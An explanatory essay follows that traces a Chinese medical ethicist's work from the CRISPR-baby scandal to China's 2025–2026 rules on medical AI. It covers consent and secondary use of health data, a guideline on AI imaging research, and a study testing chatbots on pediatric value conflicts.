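In November 2018 He Jiankui, then an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited. Investigators in Guangdong found that he had sought personal fame and profit, raised his own funds and deliberately evaded oversight. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. 區 (2020), who directed the Chinese University of Hong Kong's bioethics centre, argued in *2020 再看基因編輯嬰兒* that treating the affair as lawbreaking by individuals and institutions would not solve the ethical problems of research. 區 also noted that draft rules on new biomedical technologies, published in February 2019, seemed to have gone no further.

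On 19 March 2019 Cong gave researchers at Peking University a 90-minute talk entitled "Ethical reflections on the gene-editing case and analysis of its problems". Zhang Haihong spoke the same afternoon and drew two lessons from other scholars. One, from the American legal scholar R. Alta Charo, was that top-down regulation cannot completely control rogue scientists. The other, from Qiu Renzong, Zhai Xiaomei and Lei Ruipeng, was that governing heritable gene editing takes professional, institutional and international effort as well as regulation and law. Cong may not have drawn the same lessons.

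Later reforms partly closed the gaps. In July 2019 the central authorities announced a national science and technology ethics committee, which later approved the 2023 Measures. The Hastings Center's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?* discusses the Measures as it examines how well China has prepared to prevent another such case. Scientists working on technologies the state lists as high-risk must also meet separate requirements under the trial rules on science and technology ethics review, which extend to AI.

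None of this guarantees that a committee will hear about a secret experiment. The Measures provide other ways to catch one. Researchers must register approved studies, journals must confirm that a committee approved the work, and anyone can report a violation. But a scientist hiding an experiment will not register it, and a journal's check comes after the harm. Colleagues and hospital staff are better placed to notice in time, which is a good reason to train researchers and inspect their work.

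### Society and advisory offices

Cong was chair-elect of the Chinese Medical Association's Medical Ethics Branch by September 2018 and chaired it for the 2020–2024 term. The chair is a prominent post in the field, but the branch is a professional society, not a regulator. Health authorities and other government departments supervise ethics committees, with help from official expert committees. For example, the office of the National Health Commission's medical ethics expert committee and the Chinese Hospital Association issued the June 2023 national guide to setting up ethics committees for clinical research.

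Peking University also lists Cong as a board member of the International Association of Bioethics, but gives no dates. The association is a scholarly society that organises the World Congress of Bioethics, where the Chinese official announced the new rules in 2006.

Cong has also sat on Bayer's Bioethics Council, which advises the company. Bayer's biography of Cong dates from the 2020–2024 term at the Medical Ethics Branch. A seat on the council gives no authority over research in China, but it connects the member to a company that sponsors drug trials. A council member who also sat on a Chinese ethics committee would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Bayer's studies under the rule on conflicts of interest.

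## From health data to medical AI, 2018 to 2026

Cong's documented connection with medical AI is through work on health data. Cong has led a university centre on the ethics and law of large medical datasets and took part in an international survey on sharing genetic data. Neither was about AI itself. No article, talk or interview by Cong on AI has been found, although a fuller search of Chinese journals and conference reports might find one. Cong's profiles at the World Economic Forum and Peking University's health data institute list professionalism, ethics review and public health ethics as research interests but do not mention AI. Both profiles are probably old, so they are poor evidence about Cong's recent work.

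### The Center for Ethics and Law

The centre belongs to Peking University's National Institute of Health Data Science. Its founding date is uncertain. Peking University's web page *Center for Ethics and Law* (4 November 2019) lists Cong in the centre's leadership and consists mostly of plans, so the centre was probably new at the time. The university says Cong's department runs it from day to day.

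The centre's staff planned to survey the ethical and legal problems that people met when working with health data, look for gaps in privacy protection and find out what kept institutions from sharing data. They would also track Chinese and foreign law so that research would be ready when China revised its rules. The centre intended to publish regular reports and a Blue Book, and to propose a code of conduct for practitioners. It hoped to involve the university's lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers. Scholars at Cambridge, Miami University and Toulouse had expressed interest in working with it.

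Less is known about what the centre produced. By November 2019 its organisers had held or joined three events, including a Chinese–French workshop on protecting health data. Peking University also mentions a published consensus but doesn't describe its content, and it is unclear whether the Blue Book or the code of conduct ever appeared. The centre is evidence that Cong took on responsibility for this subject, but it is little evidence of how Cong thought hospitals should use their data.

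### "Your DNA, Your Say"

*Your DNA, Your Say* (Middleton, 2017) introduced an international survey of what the public thinks about donating DNA and medical data for others to use. The results were meant to inform the policy of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international network that promotes data sharing. The survey had 29 questions and nine short films, so participants needed no prior knowledge of genetics.

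The Wellcome Genome Campus posted Cong's biography under the project's Chinese title in September 2019. Cong's role in the project is hard to establish. Collaborators helped to recruit participants or translated the survey, and all became co-authors of the published results. Researchers at Wuhan University and Peking University's School of Public Health also took part. The two main papers have about fifty authors each, so they are weak evidence of Cong's opinions, but they contain useful data on China.

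In *Global Public Perceptions of Genomic Data Sharing* (2020), Middleton, Milne and colleagues analysed answers from 36,268 people in 22 countries, including 3,008 in China. People were generally most willing to give their data to doctors and least willing to give it to profit-making researchers. More than half of the Chinese participants trusted at least two of the possible users, such as doctors, university researchers, companies or the government, compared with fewer than half of the whole sample. People who trusted at least two users had nearly four times the odds of being willing to donate rather than unsure.

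In *Demonstrating trustworthiness when collecting and sharing genomic data*, Milne, Morley and colleagues (2021) looked at the 29,814 survey participants who would at least consider donating. The survey had asked what would help them trust the people requesting their data, and they could choose any number of answers.

| What would help people trust data users | China | All countries |
|---|---|---|
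| An option to keep other researchers from using the data | 51% | 45% |
| Knowing exactly who is using the data, and why | 46% | 53% |
| An option to withdraw the data later | 39% | 54% |
| Biographies and photos of researchers | 34% | 21% |
| Knowing who will benefit | 32% | 61% |
| Details of the penalties for misuse | 28% | 40% |

Knowing who will benefit was the most popular answer overall, but China was an extreme outlier on it. The only answer that more than half of the Chinese participants chose was the option to keep other researchers out. Milne and colleagues acknowledged that these differences may partly reflect translation. The Chinese participants also came from a market research company's online panel, which would miss many patients who seldom use the internet. Still, the result is relevant to hospitals that want to reuse records, because it suggests that many willing donors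 would value a chance to refuse further sharing. Giving patients that chance is easier than asking them to consent to every new study. But the participants were thinking about data they might volunteer, and might feel differently about records that a hospital already holds.

### Training a model on old scans

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model to detect lung cancer, using ten years of chest scans. The hospital took the scans to diagnose its patients, so training a model on them is a secondary use of health data, meaning a use other than the original purpose. Some of the patients have since died, and others have moved or changed their phone numbers. If the hospital used only the scans of patients it could reach, it would leave out many of the sickest patients, and the model might be worse.

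Ordinary ethics review assumes that a researcher can explain the study to each participant and ask for a signature. *Ethical challenges and responses of big data in healthcare* (2019), published in a Chinese journal on managing medical research, identifies the difficulty of doing this as one of the main ethical problems of health data, along with leaks and weak privacy protection. Its proposals include updated rules, changes to how institutions manage consent, and specialised multidisciplinary teams.

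The exemption for anonymised data in the 2023 Measures may not help the hospital, because medical records are sensitive and the hospital may be working with a company. Chen Lu and colleagues note that the Measures prohibit institutions from disclosing personal information to a third party without the participant's authorisation. They add that when a hospital supplies data to a partner, a contract should specify how the partner uses the data and what happens to the data afterwards.

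Relatives often sign treatment consent forms. If the hospital looks for permission in its old forms, a general clause about research might therefore record the agreement of a son or daughter rather than the patient's.

Removing names does not solve everything either. If the hospital destroys every link between a scan and a patient, it cannot find the scans of someone who later objects. If it keeps the links, patients can withdraw, but a leak could reveal their identities. Deleting a scan also does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

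Finally, the people most at risk may be patients outside the study. For patients whose scans the hospital uses, the main risk is to their privacy, but a poor model could miss cancers in patients at another hospital with different scanners. An ethics committee that considers only the participants would overlook this danger.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

Chinese policy has encouraged hospitals to adopt AI while the rules were still developing. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for the orderly use of AI in assisted diagnosis and health management. 张 (2026) reported in *AI与伦理* that in November 2025 the National Health Commission and four other departments issued opinions on "promoting and regulating" the use of AI in health care.

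A guideline directly relevant to the hospital's scans followed on 27 August 2026. The medical ethics subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee wrote it, and it covers research on AI in medical imaging, from basic algorithms to clinical testing and use. *我国人工智能医学影像研究迎来首部专项伦理指引* (Beijing Daily, 2026) described it as the first Chinese ethics guideline devoted to this field.

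刘 (2026) summarised the guideline's requirements in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*. Informed consent remains central to ethics review, but the guideline specifies when researchers may proceed without it. Research teams need a system that lets people authorise the use of their data and withdraw that authorisation. They must also process the data so that nobody can identify the patients or restore the original information.

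The last two requirements conflict, as the lung scans illustrate. The hospital could reconcile them by announcing the project, giving patients time to object, and only then destroying the link between names and scans. This would fit the Chinese preference for an opt-out in the genetic data survey. It would protect patients only if they heard about the project in time, which is doubtful for those who have lost touch with the hospital.

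The guideline also deals with harm to patients outside the study. A model must reach suitable levels of sensitivity (the share of ill people it correctly flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). Researchers must test it on different machines, in different hospitals and on different populations, and look for bias at each stage from collecting the data to evaluating the model. Wang Guoyu, a member of the subcommittee, told Liu that developers should pay particular attention to children, older people and patients with rare diseases.

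Cong's earlier views are compatible with much of this, although they do not show what Cong thinks of the guideline. In 2016 Cong wanted patients to have a stronger say in their own treatment, and a right to withdraw data serves a similar purpose. Waiving consent is harder to judge by that standard, because Cong was criticising doctors and relatives who decided for patients they could have asked, and the hospital cannot ask many of the people whose scans it holds. Cong's 2006 warning about the work of putting new review rules into practice applies more directly, since a committee that has spent years reading drug trial plans may not be able to tell whether a model has been tested adequately.

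### The Medical Ethics Branch's 2026 meeting

The branch that Cong used to chair held its 25th annual conference in Hefei in 2026, and AI was among the subjects. Liu Junrong, the current chair, said that the ability of ethics committees varied widely between institutions. Because no member can know every new technology, Liu thought a committee needed suitable experts among its members or had to at least hire independent advisers. Liu also wanted researchers to follow the approved plan and consent form in practice. When one committee accepts another's review, Liu thought, this should save time without doing away with review. Accepting reviews in this way matters for imaging models because they need testing at several hospitals.

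Liu described ethics as a "navigator" for technology rather than a "brake". The comparison may reassure developers, but it leaves out an ethics committee's power to refuse or suspend a study.

Zhang Daqing, a historian of medicine at Peking University, was more concerned with who bears the risks. Zhang argued that older people and others with little digital experience gain less from medical AI, are less able to recognise its dangers and have little influence on the rules. Zhang also cited surveys in which Chinese medical staff knew about medical AI and expected much from it, but seldom used it. Zhang thought their trust depends partly on whether anyone has settled who is responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis is wrong, and on whether the hospital shares the risk.

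Since the early 2000s, Cong had observed self-protection among Chinese doctors, which could also affect how they use medical AI. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may follow the software's advice against their own judgement, or ignore it, depending on which choice would be easier to defend. Requiring a doctor to check every result does not remove this incentive.

### Chatbots and the family

Zhang Siwei (2026), in *生成式医学人工智能伦理治理须加强*, reported on a Chinese expert consensus on hospital use of generative AI, which produces text and can talk to patients. Thirty-nine specialists in medicine, ethics, AI, law and health management agreed on 28 recommendations after two rounds of consultation. They treated AI as an assistant whose output a doctor must review, and wanted patients to be able to refuse its involvement. They also addressed the family's part in decisions, a question that generative AI raises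 again. The team acknowledged that the consensus has no legal force and that expert agreement is not evidence of better results for patients.

The team then turned some of the recommendations into a test called GUARDIAN. They gave 12 AI systems 53 scenarios involving conflicts of values in children's medicine, and 18 experts rated the 636 answers without knowing which system had produced them. The researchers wanted to know whether a system answered, refused, asked for clarification or referred the case to someone else at the right point, and how emotional appeals or claims of authority affected it.

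Family authority raises fewer problems in children's medicine than in the setting Cong studied, because parents normally decide for a young child. A harder case would be a competent adult with cancer whose relatives have asked everyone to keep quiet about it. The patient can now put the scan report into a chatbot and ask what it means. If a hospital runs the chatbot, someone has to decide in advance whether it will answer. Requiring a doctor to check the reply does not resolve this if the doctor has already agreed to the family's request.
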